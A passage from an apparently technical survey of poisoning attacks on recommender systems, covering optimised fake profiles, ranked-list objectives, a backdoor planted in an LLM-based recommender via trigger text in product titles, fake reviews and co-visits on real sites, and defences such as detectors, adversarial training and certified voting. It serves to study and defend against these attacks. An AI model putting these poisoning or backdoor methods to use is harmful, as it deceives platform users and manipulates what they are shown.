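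A high p-value means only that this test found no clear difference between fake and real profiles. They may still differ in ways the test can't measure, or the sample may be too small. Suppose fake users rate one film 30 percentage points more often than real users do, and another film 30 points less often. The average difference is zero, so a paired t-test on those rates would miss a pattern that is obvious when you look at each film separately.

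Li and colleagues also used this p-value to choose β. They settled on 0.6 because the p-value levelled off there without making the attack much less damaging. They had in effect tuned the attack to pass this test, so passing it is little evidence of how the attack would fare against a different one. A defender could check how extreme each user's ratings are, or whether a group of new accounts all rated the same obscure film. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, look for sudden shifts in the item vectors.

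Fang and colleagues later tested both 2016 attacks against a detector, a classifier trained on six features of each user's ratings. The recommender discarded every user the detector flagged. They used ratings from Yelp, a review site for local businesses, and measured the hit rate, the share of real users whose ten recommendations included the target.

| Fake users, relative to real ones | Attack | Hit rate, no detector | Hit rate, with detector |
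|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Projected gradient | 41.6% | 11.4% |
| 1% | Imitation | 41.0% | 15.9% |
| 3% | Projected gradient | 49.2% | 33.0% |
| 3% | Imitation | 51.3% | 36.7% |

Without an attack, the hit rate was about 0.15%. Both attacks worked with far fewer fake users than the MovieLens availability attack seemed to need, probably because a typical Yelp business has few real ratings for the fake ones to outweigh. Businesses had an average of 20 ratings each, and 1% of the users came to about 115 fake accounts.

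Imitation helped, but at 1% the detector still removed more than half of its effect. Fang and colleagues had trained the detector on 800 fake profiles produced by the same attack it then had to detect, an advantage a real platform might lack.

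## Promoting an item in the ranked lists of an unknown recommender

The 2016 attacks on matrix factorisation changed predicted ratings, and the attacker knew the victim's algorithm and data. Most working recommenders show each user a short ranked list and learn mainly from clicks, views and purchases. Platforms rarely disclose their algorithms. Later attackers therefore try to get an item onto as many users' lists as possible, often without knowing what kind of model produces them.

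### Ranks and clicks

A predicted rating changes smoothly with the training data, but a rank changes in jumps. Suppose the tenth film on a user's list has a predicted score of 4.2. Raising a target film's score from 2.0 to 4.1 has no effect on the top ten, while raising it from 4.1 to 4.3 puts the film on the list. The gradient of the hit rate is therefore zero almost everywhere, as with BERTopic's clusters.

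Attackers get around this by optimising a smooth substitute. Fang and colleagues compare the target's predicted score with that of every item on a user's current list. With t for the target and Γ for the list, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_u \sum_{i\in\Gamma_u} g\left(\hat r_{ui}-\hat r_{ut}\right), \qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}.$$

Each term is close to 1 when the target trails the listed item and close to 0 when it leads. The constant b sets how gradual the change is. Fang and colleagues use 0.01, which makes g almost a step function. The slope of g is 25 when the two scores are equal but only about 0.005 when the target trails by 0.1, so the attack in effect concentrates on users for whom the target just misses the list.

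Tang and colleagues use a different substitute, the softmax loss:

$$-\sum_u \log \frac{e^{\hat r_{ut}}}{\sum_i e^{\hat r_{ui}}}.$$

If p is the fraction inside the logarithm, raising the target's score for a user lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p. With thousands of items, p is near zero for most users, so the loss gives about the same weight to a user whose list the target will never reach as to one whose list it just misses. DADA, a later attack and one of the baselines in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, gives more weight to users who are easy to manipulate.

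Click data creates a separate difficulty for the attacker. A table of clicks has a 1 for every click and a 0 everywhere else, and a 0 may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it. Weighted matrix factorisation (WRMF), a standard method for such data, fits the zeros as well as the ones but gives them less weight. There are so many zeros that they can still keep a promoted item's score low. Suppose each vector is a single number, 6,000 real users with a factor of 1 have never clicked an item, and 60 fake users with the same factor click it. If a click has a weight of 20, a zero has a weight of 1 and the penalty is negligible, the item's factor is 1,200 / 7,200, or about 0.17, whereas it would be near 1 if the model ignored the zeros.

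A fake user also either clicks an item or doesn't, and clicking too many items would look suspicious. The optimiser works with fractional values and then converts them to clicks, typically by setting each fake user's N largest values to 1 and the rest to 0. If N is 2 and the values are 0.70, 0.40, 0.39 and 0.10, this drops the third item even though it was almost as useful as the second.

### Concentrating on influential users

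Fang and colleagues attack recommenders that use star ratings. They use the fractional values only to choose which filler items a fake user rates. The fake user gives the target the highest rating and each filler item a random rating close to its real average. This is the reverse of the 2016 projected gradient attack.

They design the fake users one at a time, adding each to the data before starting on the next. They also optimise over only 400 real users, those whose ratings most affect the predictions for the target. To find them, they use the influence function to estimate how removing user k's rating of item j would change user o's predicted rating of the target:

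$$\frac{1}{|E|}\,\nabla_\theta \hat r_{ot}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_{kj}.$$

Here |E| is the number of ratings, ℓ is the loss on the removed rating and H is the Hessian of the training loss. User k's influence is the sum of the absolute changes over every user o and every item that user k rated.

The paper defines a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so taking the 400 users with the highest scores gives the exact maximum. Yet it describes this selection as NP-hard and proves that a greedy method achieves at least 63% of the maximum. The formula doesn't account for the real difficulty, which is that the effect of removing several users together may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

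The Yelp experiments show how much each part of the method contributes. The figures are top-ten hit rates with no detector in place. Without an attack, the rate was 0.15%.

| Fake users, relative to real ones | 2016 imitation attack | List objective, all users | List objective, 400 random users | List objective, 400 influential users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.5% | 17.6% | 23.0% | 16.5% | 22.6% |
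| 1% | 41.0% | 43.2% | 41.7% | 44.2% |
| 3% | 51.3% | 53.2% | 49.2% | 54.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the new objective, which targets the ranked lists. Restricting the calculation to influential users adds at most about one percentage point to the hit rate, and with 0.5% fake users it does slightly worse than using everyone. The new objective helps most when the attacker has few fake accounts. With about 35 fake users (0.3%), it more than doubles the older attack's hit rate, but at 1% the difference is only three percentage points.

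The attack also worked when the attacker saw only some of the ratings and guessed the length of the recommender's vectors. The attacker still knew that the recommender used matrix factorisation.

### The missing part of the gradient

Tang and colleagues noticed that the earlier attacks on recommenders left out part of the gradient. If z is the fake data, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_z A = \frac{\partial A}{\partial z} + \frac{\partial A}{\partial \hat\theta}\,\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial z}.$$

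The first term is the direct effect of the fake data on the predictions with the model's parameters held fixed. The second is the effect of retraining. Earlier attacks kept only the first term. This was possible because alternating minimisation gives a formula for item vectors in which the fake ratings appear directly. When gradient descent trains the same model, the predictions depend on the fake data only through the parameters, so the first term is zero and the second is the whole gradient.

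To calculate the second term, Tang and colleagues train a surrogate by gradient descent and differentiate through its updates, the unrolling method described earlier for classifiers. To save memory, they also tried differentiating through only the last few of its 100 updates.

In a test on synthetic data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items, the attack put the target item on 56.8% of real users' top-ten lists when the attacker used the full calculation, and on 36.8% when the attacker used only the last five updates. Because one account in ten was fake and there were so few items, these figures are weak evidence of the danger to a real site.

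However, the complete gradient did not produce the strongest attack when the surrogate was an autoencoder (a network that compresses each item's clicks and then reconstructs them). Tang and colleagues suggest that the noise in an approximate gradient can help the search escape a poor solution.

They then tested the attack on models other than the surrogate, using check-ins at 14,000 venues by 13,100 users of the social app Gowalla. The attacker added 131 fake users to promote five venues, and the hit rate was the share of real users whose top 50 included at least one of the five. For popular venues, the hit rate rose from 10.1% to 14.1% on WRMF, the same type of model as the surrogate. It rose from 15.0% to 25.5% on a recommender that compares items by the users they share, without using vectors, but only from 11.8% to 12.5% on neural collaborative filtering. The attack's effect on the surrogate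 is therefore a poor guide to its effect on an unknown model, which may be easier to manipulate.

The paper concludes that unpopular venues are harder to promote. On WRMF, the hit rate for venues in the less popular half rose 37-fold, from 0.05% to 1.83%, but this added only about 230 users, compared with about 510 for the popular venues. A venue's owner would presumably care more about the number of additional users than the ratio.

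### Planning for a different model

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* starts from the problem that an attack can work less well when the victim model differs from the surrogate. In its tests on film data, Tang and colleagues' attack raised the top-ten hit rate by 32% on the surrogate's own model type but by only 16% to 22% on three others. The paper attributes this difference to the fake data overfitting the surrogate, exploiting details of its parameters that other models don't share.

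Their remedy adds a third level to the bilevel problem:

$$\min_{z \in Z}\; \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; L_{\text{atk}}\left(\hat\theta(z)+\Delta\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta(z)=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\, D \cup z).$$

The innermost problem is still the surrogate's training. The middle problem shifts the trained parameters by at most ε in whatever way most weakens the attack. The attacker then chooses the fake data that works best despite this shift.

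Finding the worst shift exactly would be slow, so the attacker takes a single step of length ε up the slope of the attack loss:

$$\Delta = \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{atk}}(\hat\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{atk}}(\hat\theta)\|}.$$

The attacker calculates the gradient for the fake clicks at the shifted parameters, updates the clicks, keeps the top N for each fake user and retrains the surrogate. The extra step adds little time, increasing a run on the film data from 465 seconds to 483.

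For example, one set of fake users might give an attack loss of 1.00 on the surrogate, with a slope of 4, and another might give 1.10, with a slope of 1. An ordinary attacker picks the first because its loss is lower. If ε is 0.05, the worst nearby losses are about 1.20 and 1.15, so the sharpness-aware attacker picks the second.

The paper supports the method with a bound on the attack loss at the victim's parameters, θ_v:

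$$L_{\text{atk}}(\theta_v) \le L_{\text{atk}}(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{atk}}(\hat\theta)\| + \tfrac12 C\varepsilon^2.$$

C limits how quickly the slope can change. The middle step approximately produces the first two terms on the right, so minimising the worst nearby loss also lowers the bound.

The bound holds only if the victim's parameters lie within ε of the surrogate's. The paper argues that recommenders trained on the same data tend to learn similar vectors, but even two copies of the same model can be far apart. For example, a user and an item that both have a factor of 2 get a predicted score of 4, as they would if both factors were −2, but the two sets of parameters are 5.7 apart, more than 100 times the ε of 0.05 used in the main experiments. A model with a different structure may use its vectors differently, and then the distance means little. The evidence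 for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

### Small gains on real lists

The main test used MovieLens-1M, with 6,014 users and 3,232 films, and counted only five-star ratings as clicks. The attacker added 60 fake users (1%), who could each click up to 38 films, and tried to promote five randomly chosen films. A hit meant at least one of the five appeared in a real user's top 20. WRMF was the surrogate. LightGCN, one of the other victim models, repeatedly averages the vectors of users and items that are linked by clicks.

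| Attack | Hit rate on WRMF | Hit rate on LightGCN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14% | 4.17% |
| Target films plus random films | 6.20% | 4.16% |
| 2016 projected gradient | 6.72% | 4.34% |
| Tang and colleagues | 7.43% | 4.91% |
| Tang and colleagues, with the sharpness step | 7.83% | 6.42% |

The second row shows the simple baseline missing from the 2016 experiments. It had almost no effect here, so the optimisation matters at this budget.

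With the sharpness step, the hit rate on LightGCN is 1.5 percentage points (31%) higher than under Tang and colleagues' attack and 2.25 points (54%) higher than with no attack. The 2.25-point gain means that about 135 more people see any of the five films, or a little over two per fake account. On WRMF, the step adds 0.4 points, about the same as the reported variation between runs, while the gain on LightGCN is several times the variation.

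Compared with Tang and colleagues' attack, the attack raises hit rates by 30% on BPR, another factorisation method, and by 5% on WRMF. The paper's text credits the step with increases of 48% and 27%, which are easy to misread because they compare the attack with no attack.

The attack achieves very little on a larger catalogue. On a dataset of 52,643 Amazon users and 91,599 books, the full attack on LightGCN used 526 fake accounts and raised the hit rate from 0.158% to 0.188%, which means it reached about 16 more people. The attack also achieves little for obscure items on MovieLens. When the five films came from the less popular 80%, the hit rate on LightGCN rose from 0.46% to 0.88%, an increase of about 25 people.

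Some of the results are puzzling. The sharpness-aware attack on LightGCN reached a hit rate of only 6.08% when the attacker also used LightGCN as the surrogate, less than the 6.42% it reached with a different surrogate. The hit rates on WRMF and BPR in that experiment are identical to the earlier ones, and the no-attack rate for one other model changes from 1.52% to 2.42% between tables that should agree. These discrepancies are a reason not to rely on any single number, but they don't undermine the general pattern of a larger gain on unfamiliar models than on WRMF, because it also appears on Gowalla.

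The attacker in these tests can also see every real user's clicks. *Spattack* (2025) argues that this common assumption is often unrealistic, because interaction data on working platforms tends to be sparse, distributed or private.

### Aiming at one group of users

An advertiser or political campaign may want to reach only some users. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* adapts its attack to this purpose by replacing the softmax loss with a difference between two averages. The attacker raises the target items' average score in the chosen group and lowers it among other users who don't already have those items on their lists. Unlike an attack meant to make a recommender less fair, this one creates a gap between the groups only as a means of delivering particular items to particular people.

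The experiment targeted the 1,705 women in MovieLens-1M and measured their top-ten hit rate minus that of the 4,309 men. For films already popular with women, the gap on LightGCN was 3.5 percentage points without an attack, 5.0 with Tang and colleagues' method and 6.3 with the sharpness step. The measure doesn't show how much of the increase came from recommending the films to more women and how much from recommending them to fewer men.

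For unpopular films on WRMF, the paper reports that the step improved the attack by 600%. The gap grew from 0.14 to 1.05 points. If the men's rate stayed the same, the increase amounts to about 15 more women.

### Poisoning sequences without gradients

Many recommenders also use the order of a user's actions to predict what comes next. A generative recommender does this in much the same way that a language model continues a sentence. It represents each product by a short code, such as three numbers. It reads the codes in a user's history and generates the code of the next product one number at a time, keeping several of the most probable codes to make a ranked list.

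An outsider who can see only the recommendations can't calculate a gradient through the recommender. They can instead train an attacker by trial and error against a local imitation of it, as the earlier attack LOKI did with reinforcement learning. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) queries the recommender itself instead of an imitation.

The attacker can add fake histories, see the full catalogue and request recommendations for any history, but doesn't know the model's parameters, the product codes or any real user's history. Every fake history ends with a popular "trigger" product followed by the target. In one pair, the trigger is a digital caliper and the target is an obscure metal hose clamp. The aim is to get the clamp recommended to people who have just chosen the caliper.

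Most of the gain comes from pairing the trigger with the target. On a set of Amazon industrial products, fake histories making up 1% of the data raised the target's top-ten hit rate by 0.1 percentage points when they consisted of random products followed by the target. Inserting the trigger just before the target raised the gain to 43.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues then improve the products that come before the trigger, which they call the prefix. They query the recommender with candidate prefixes of one or two products and discard any for which the trigger doesn't appear among the recommendations. Each remaining prefix Q gets a score:

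$$U(Q)=\phi(r(Q))^{w_r}\,\text{pop}(Q)^{w_p}.$$

Here r is the trigger's rank after that prefix, and φ falls as the rank gets worse. The attacker estimates the popularity term from how often the products appear in the recommender's own lists, and the two weights set the balance. A good prefix is therefore one that many real users might have in their histories and after which the recommender ranks the trigger high. The attacker draws prefixes at random with probability proportional to exp(U/α), so better ones appear more often but the fake histories still vary. On a dataset of short videos, 100 queries were enough for almost the full effect.

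The table gives the increase in the target's top-ten hit rate, in percentage points, for two sizes of attack.

| Dataset | Random prefixes, 0.5% | Chosen prefixes, 0.5% | Random prefixes, 1% | Chosen prefixes, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 19.9 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Choosing the prefixes helps more at the smaller budget for both sets of Amazon products, but slightly more at the larger budget for the videos. For office products at a 1% budget, random prefixes do just as well as chosen ones, and better when the list has only five places.

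These numbers are much larger than the MovieLens results, but they cover only histories that end with the trigger. In the video data, each trigger accounts for roughly 1% of recorded views. If a similar share of histories end with it, a gain of 23 points among those users is only 0.2 or 0.3 points across all users. That may still suit a seller who wants to reach people as they choose a related product.

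The target videos were also obscure, each appearing between one and five times in the real data. If every recorded view counts as one training history, a 1% budget supplies about 380 fake histories, or 19 for each of 20 pairs, which is easily enough to outnumber a target's real appearances.

Ordinary recommendations for the two product datasets stayed about as accurate as before. For the videos, the share of users' real next choices that appeared in the top ten recommendations fell from 6% to 4% in the smaller attack, which the paper calls a minor drop. A standard detector, set to flag 1% of real users, caught at most 1.2% of the fake ones, little better than flagging users at random. But the attack leaves a specific pattern in which an obscure product suddenly keeps following the same popular one, and neither of the paper's two detection tests checks for this directly.

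Using one item as a bridge to another also works outside generative models. *IndirectAD* (2025) tested this on three recommender models and four datasets, and increased the target item's exposure with fake profiles amounting to as little as 0.05% of users.

### Poisoning through product descriptions

Some recommenders give a language model the titles of the products in a user's history and ask it to choose the next product. Sellers normally write these titles, so an attacker who is a seller can poison the text as well as the clicks.

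In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) planted a backdoor in a recommender called LLaRA. They added a short trigger, such as "5v", to several product titles and created fake users who chose those products after random or copied histories. When these examples made up 1% of the training data, LLaRA learned to pick almost any product with the trigger in its title. It chose the marked product in 96% to 100% of tests on music, films and games, and its accuracy on ordinary titles hardly changed. In these tests, the list of candidates already included the marked product. On a large site, an earlier stage of the system may have to select the product first.

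In another test, Ning and colleagues poisoned one of only 16 examples used to train a recommender, or about 6% of the data.

*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who knows neither the model nor the instructions it receives. The attacker uses another language model to guess those instructions from public user histories, then repeatedly combines and rewrites the guesses that best predict users' next choices. This search replaces gradient-based optimisation, since changes of wording have no gradient. The attacker also makes small changes to real histories, queries the victim model with them and trains a surrogate model on the recommendations it returns. Guided by the surrogate, the attacker rewrites the target item's title and adds fake histories that favour the item. In the paper's experiments,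 this raised the exposure of unpopular products more than competing attacks did.

*VENOMREC* (2026) extends this kind of promotion to recommenders that combine language with other kinds of data, such as images.

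## Fake profiles on working platforms and the defences against them

The recommender attacks in the previous two sections ran on researchers' own computers, against models trained on public datasets. The evidence from working websites involves much cruder methods that don't use gradients. In one study, researchers changed the recommendations on YouTube and four other sites with automated browsing. In another, researchers followed sellers who bought reviews on Amazon.

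### Profiles designed by hand

Researchers were already testing fake profiles in the early 2000s, when they called the practice "shilling", after the accomplices who pose as satisfied customers. A shilling profile gives the target item the highest rating, or the lowest if the attacker wants to demote it. A simple rule supplies the other ratings:

- In a random attack, the fake user rates randomly chosen items.
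- In an average attack, the fake user gives each of these items a rating close to its real average.
- In a bandwagon attack, the fake user rates popular items.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, trace the random attack to a 2004 paper by Lam and Riedl and the bandwagon attack to a 2005 paper by Burke and co-workers. The random, bandwagon and average attacks require no knowledge of the recommender's algorithm. The average attack needs the most information, because the attacker has to know or estimate the average rating of every item used. The bandwagon attack relies on knowing which items are popular, which anyone can find out.

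Rating popular items also gives a fake user more in common with real ones. Suppose a site has 10,000 items and a real user has rated 100 of them. A fake user who rates 50 random items will share half an item with that person on average. If the 50 items are bestsellers that 30% of users have rated, the fake user will share 15 with a real user on average. This overlap matters most for recommenders that base their predictions on similar users, but it also helps the attacker against matrix factorisation, where shared ratings determine how close the fake user's vector is to those of real users.

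These rules can be too weak when an attacker can add only a few fake users. In the MovieLens test from the previous section, adding 1% fake users who clicked the target films and some random ones had almost no effect.

### Fake visits on five websites

The most direct test on working recommenders comes from Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*. They studied lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which depend on how often visitors look at two items in the same session. YouTube had published a formula for the similarity between two videos:

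$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_i\, w_j}.$$

Here w_ij is the number of times people watched both videos, and w_i and w_j are the videos' total views. Amazon's published version divides by the square root of the product instead.

The formula favours items with few views. Suppose the last video on a list has 10,000 views and shares 500 of them with the video being watched, a ratio of 0.05. A target with 1,000 views, none of them shared, would need 53 fake co-visits to overtake it, because 53 / 1,053 is just above 0.05. A target with 10,000 views, none of them shared, would need 527. YouTube limited this effect by leaving videos with very few views off its lists.

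An attacker with a fixed number of fake visits has to decide which items to pair with the target. Yang and colleagues treated this as a linear optimisation problem, in which the attacker tries to reach as many viewers as possible with those visits. Since the recommender applies a formula to counts, the attacker can calculate the effect of each extra visit without training a surrogate model.

The attack ran for three weeks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, with 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each site. On YouTube, a promoted video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average, and the attack worked on more than half of the videos chosen for pairing with a target. A promoted restaurant on Yelp appeared in the lists of more than 20 others, and a promoted person on LinkedIn gained about 15 appearances.

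For each target, the YouTube videos whose lists changed had more than 600,000 views in total, but most or all of those views came before the lists changed, so the figure indicates the size of the potential audience rather than how many people saw the promoted video. The researchers avoided very popular videos, which would have required more fake visits than their single computer could make.

Demotion also worked but needed more visits because the attacker has to push several other items above the target. Changes took one or two days to appear. The reported results stop after 21 days, so they don't show how long the new recommendations would have lasted without further visits.

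This attack changed the output of real recommenders, but those recommenders were essentially tables of counters, with no user or item vectors to distort. Google researchers had already described a neural recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues said it was unclear whether their attack would work on it.

### The market for Amazon reviews

Sellers who buy reviews want to change the star average and review count that shoppers see. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) found about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups between October 2019 and June 2020. The groups averaged about 16,000 members. A recruit bought the product, left a five-star review and received a refund, sometimes with a few dollars extra.

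Few of the products were new or badly rated. The median product already had 45 reviews and a rating of 4.5 stars when the researchers first saw its seller asking for reviews.

He and colleagues compared these products with competitors they had not seen buying reviews. The table converts their estimates to percentages where necessary. A lower sales rank or search position is better.

| Outcome | First two weeks of recruiting | Next two weeks |
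|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | up 0.11 stars | no clear change |
| Number of new reviews per week | up about 56% | up about 38% |
| Sales rank | down 23% | down 22% |
| Search position | down 34% | down 35% |

The sellers also advertised more and cut prices slightly at about the same time, so the reviews may not explain the whole improvement. To isolate the reviews' effect, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. The sellers of 74 products began recruiting around the time of the deletion, and those products' review counts barely rose. They compared these products with 1,307 others whose sellers had started at other times.

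The products that kept their new reviews improved their sales rank by about 31% relative to the unlucky group. The paper reports a 45.5% reduction, but 45.5% is how much higher the unlucky group's rank number was by comparison. Part of the gap arose because the unlucky products' sales were falling. The successful products improved by about 16% compared with their own earlier rank.

The higher ratings lasted two to four weeks, and sales fell once recruiting stopped, but the products still had most of their gain in search position two months later. One-star reviews became more common after the campaigns, especially for new products. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, one-star reviews made up more than 20% of ratings two months after recruiting ended.

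Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products in the sample. Half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, by which time many sellers had finished their campaigns. The US Federal Trade Commission also brought a case over paid Amazon reviews in February 2019, and Britain's competition authority opened an investigation into misleading reviews in May 2020.

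The study by He and colleagues doesn't show whether the reviews changed any trained recommender. It measured search positions, not personal recommendations, and Amazon's search ranking may respond to ratings, review counts and sales without learning from individual reviewers' tastes.

By the paper's calculation, a seller whose $25 product costs $15 to make needs about 2.4 extra sales to recover the cost of one fake review. In a simulation, an attacker can add dozens of other items to each fake profile for free, but on a site that learns from purchases, a real attacker would have to buy each one. For this reason, Yang and colleagues left lists based on purchases out of their experiment. Optimised profiles are therefore more plausible on sites that learn from clicks and views.

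### Giving the attacker less to work with

A platform can make attacks harder to plan by publishing less information. eBay didn't display how often people had viewed each item, so Yang and colleagues had to estimate it. A smaller share of their attempts succeeded there than on YouTube. In a simulation, replacing exact view counts with ranges 2,000 views wide reduced the attack's effect by about 40%. But an attacker who could see only the recommendation lists and the number of reviews still had almost a third of the effect of one who knew everything.

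Limits on what each account can contribute would also help. Yang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to registered users and counting only a few co-visits per user for any pair of items. An attacker would then need many accounts instead of one computer making repeated visits. Yang and colleagues also suggest looking for obscure items that suddenly share many visits with other items, which might catch the 2026 attack on generative recommenders described earlier.

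### Looking for unusual users

A platform can also remove suspicious users before training, as in the Yelp experiment described earlier. But even a detector that rarely flags real users can remove more of them than fake ones. Suppose 10,000 of a site's million accounts are fake, and the detector catches half of them while wrongly flagging 1% of real users. It would remove 5,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones. If the platform required stronger evidence before flagging an account, it would remove fewer real users but miss more fakes.

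Attackers can also adapt their behaviour to evade the detector. On Yelp, the 2016 imitation attack remained partly effective even against a detector trained to catch it.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) shows that a recommender with a built-in fraud detector can still be poisoned. The paper's attack, MetaC, succeeded against GraphRfi, a recommender that learns to identify fraudsters while it learns users' tastes. GraphRfi learns from accounts labelled as real or fake, and clean labels are hard to obtain. If some fake users are labelled real, the detector learns to accept others like them. The paper's replacement treats the labels as uncertain, and it outperformed the other defences in the paper's tests.

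### Training on simulated attacks

Adversarial training leaves suspicious users in the data and tries to make the model less sensitive to them. In the standard version for recommenders, the learner minimises

$$L(\theta) + c\,L(\theta + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta + \Delta).$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is the loss after the small shift in the user and item vectors that increases it most, and c sets the weight of this term. The learner approximates this shift with a single gradient step that increases the training loss. The sharpness-aware attacker in the previous section uses the same approximation, but its step increases the attack loss.

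Shifting the vectors is only a rough imitation of poisoning, which adds new users to the data. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021) argue that this mismatch makes the standard method ineffective for models that fit their training data very well. In their alternative, adversarial poisoning training (APT), the defender also adds fake users, but chooses ones that reduce the model's training error, estimating each one's influence on that error much as an attacker would.

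Wu and colleagues tested APT against five attacks on four datasets. They report that it improved robustness significantly more than competing defences and usually improved ordinary recommendations too. They also proved that APT can raise an upper bound on robustness, which makes more protection possible but doesn't guarantee any particular amount. But the defender can't tell which existing users are fake, so reducing the training error may mean fitting some of the attacker's data better.

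Zhang, Cao and colleagues kept the standard method but varied the size of the shift by user. They had run random and bandwagon attacks on Gowalla data and checked ten times during training whether each user's top 50 included a target venue. Most users' lists never did, and almost nobody's did at every check. A shift large enough to protect the vulnerable users could therefore spoil recommendations for everyone else.

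The defender doesn't know which items the attacker is promoting, so it can't look for vulnerable users directly. Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that users with a low training loss, whose behaviour the model fitted well, were more likely to be recommended the target item. This is probably because a model that learns more of the patterns in the data also learns more of the false ones. Their method gives these users larger shifts. Across several models and attacks, it reduced the attacks' average success by about 22% and improved ordinary recommendations by about 12%.

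*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, by the same group, introduces another version, PamaCF, which also adapts the shift to each user.

In 2026, *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tested three defences against attacks aimed at one group of MovieLens users: APT, PamaCF and a detector of unusual patterns of variation between users. The attack doesn't take defences into account, so the tests can't show how well these three would work against an attacker who knew about them.

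Such an attacker could train the surrogate with the same defence and optimise the fake clicks against it. A similar strategy worked in the earlier spam-filter experiments.

### Letting many models vote

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed *PORE* to give a guarantee against fake users that holds whatever ratings they give. PORE trains many recommenders, each on a small random sample of users. Each model votes for one item for each user in its sample, and the system recommends to each user the ten items with the most votes. If only a few users are fake, many samples will contain none, so the models trained on those samples will vote as they would have without the attack.

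Let n be the number of real users, e the number of fake ones and s the number of users in each sample. Among the models that vote for a given real user, the share with no fake users in their sample is

$$\pi = \binom{n-1}{s-1} \Big/ \binom{n+e-1}{s-1}.$$

Suppose items a and b had vote shares q_a and q_b before the attack. In the worst case, every contaminated model votes for b. Item a still stays ahead if

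$$\pi q_a > \pi q_b + (1-\pi), \quad\text{or}\quad q_a - q_b > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

This is a rearranged form of the paper's condition for a single rival. It connects the margin of victory to the number of fake users that the result can withstand. For MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and the default sample of 500, the formula gives these values:

| Fake users | Voting models with no fake users | Lead needed over one rival |
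|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 9 percentage points |
| 3 | 77% | 30 points |
| 5 | 65% | 54 points |
| 8 | 50% | 99 points |

Few items have leads this large, but an item can fall behind several rivals and still be in the top ten. Suppose a film has 12% of a user's votes and its ten strongest rivals have 6% each. Five fake users could cut the film's share to 7.8% and raise any one rival's to 39%. But all ten rivals would have to overtake the film to push it off the list. Their combined share can't exceed 74%, an average of 7.4% each, so at least one rival would stay below the film, and the film would remain in the top ten.

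Jia and colleagues' main theoretical advance was to count rivals together in this way. An older guarantee, designed for classifiers, handles them one at a time. It would fail in this example after a single fake user, because the film leads by only six points. It also guaranteed nothing on the larger MovieLens-10M dataset with one fake user.

PORE's guarantee also covers only small numbers of fake users. Its theorem implies that, with the default settings on MovieLens-1M, even a film that every model chose for a user is guaranteed its place in the recommendations against at most 27 fake users, or 0.45% of the number of real users. The attacks on this dataset in the previous section used 60. An attack of that size might still fail against PORE, but the theorem doesn't rule out its success.

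Smaller samples are less likely to contain a fake user, so they extend the guarantee to larger attacks, but they also give each model less data to learn from. Jia and colleagues found that voting reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. The table shows the share of the top ten recommendations that matched films the user had rated, which the researchers had kept out of training.

| Dataset and method | One model | PORE |
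|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, item similarity | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens-100k, BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens-1M, item similarity | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

The MovieLens-1M figures come from samples of 1,000 users, twice the default. At that size, the guarantee can cover at most 13 fake users, down from 27 at the default. Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy for other sample sizes, but the exact figures in the table don't apply to the settings with the stronger guarantee.

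Computing time is a larger drawback. The default is to train 100,000 models, which together process about 8,000 times as many user records as MovieLens-1M contains. A platform can make good recommendations with far fewer models, but its estimates of the vote shares are then less precise, which weakens the guarantee. For MovieLens-10M, the researchers trained only 1,000 models.

The calculation also starts from clean ratings, so a platform that already has unknown fake users can run the vote but can't simply treat its current data as the starting point.

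PORE defends against attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general, but most of the attackers in this section wanted to promote something. Even if six of a user's ten recommendations are guaranteed to survive, an attacker might still place the target item among the other four. A guaranteed limit on how many real users could be shown a promoted item would be more relevant, but Jia and colleagues left that to future work.

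## Training records that widen the gap between groups

An attacker who can compute harmful training records for a classifier can use the same method to make the classifier less fair. Solans and colleagues changed only what the attacker maximises. The learner still trains in the ordinary way, with no fairness constraint, and the attacker still improves each poisoned record in small steps along the implicit gradient.

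### A smooth substitute for the ratio

The attacker wants to lower the disparate-impact ratio, which is the unprivileged group's approval rate divided by the privileged group's. Like a recommender's hit rate, this ratio changes in jumps, so its gradient doesn't help the attacker.

Solans and colleagues replaced the ratio with a sum of losses over clean validation data containing p unprivileged and m privileged people:

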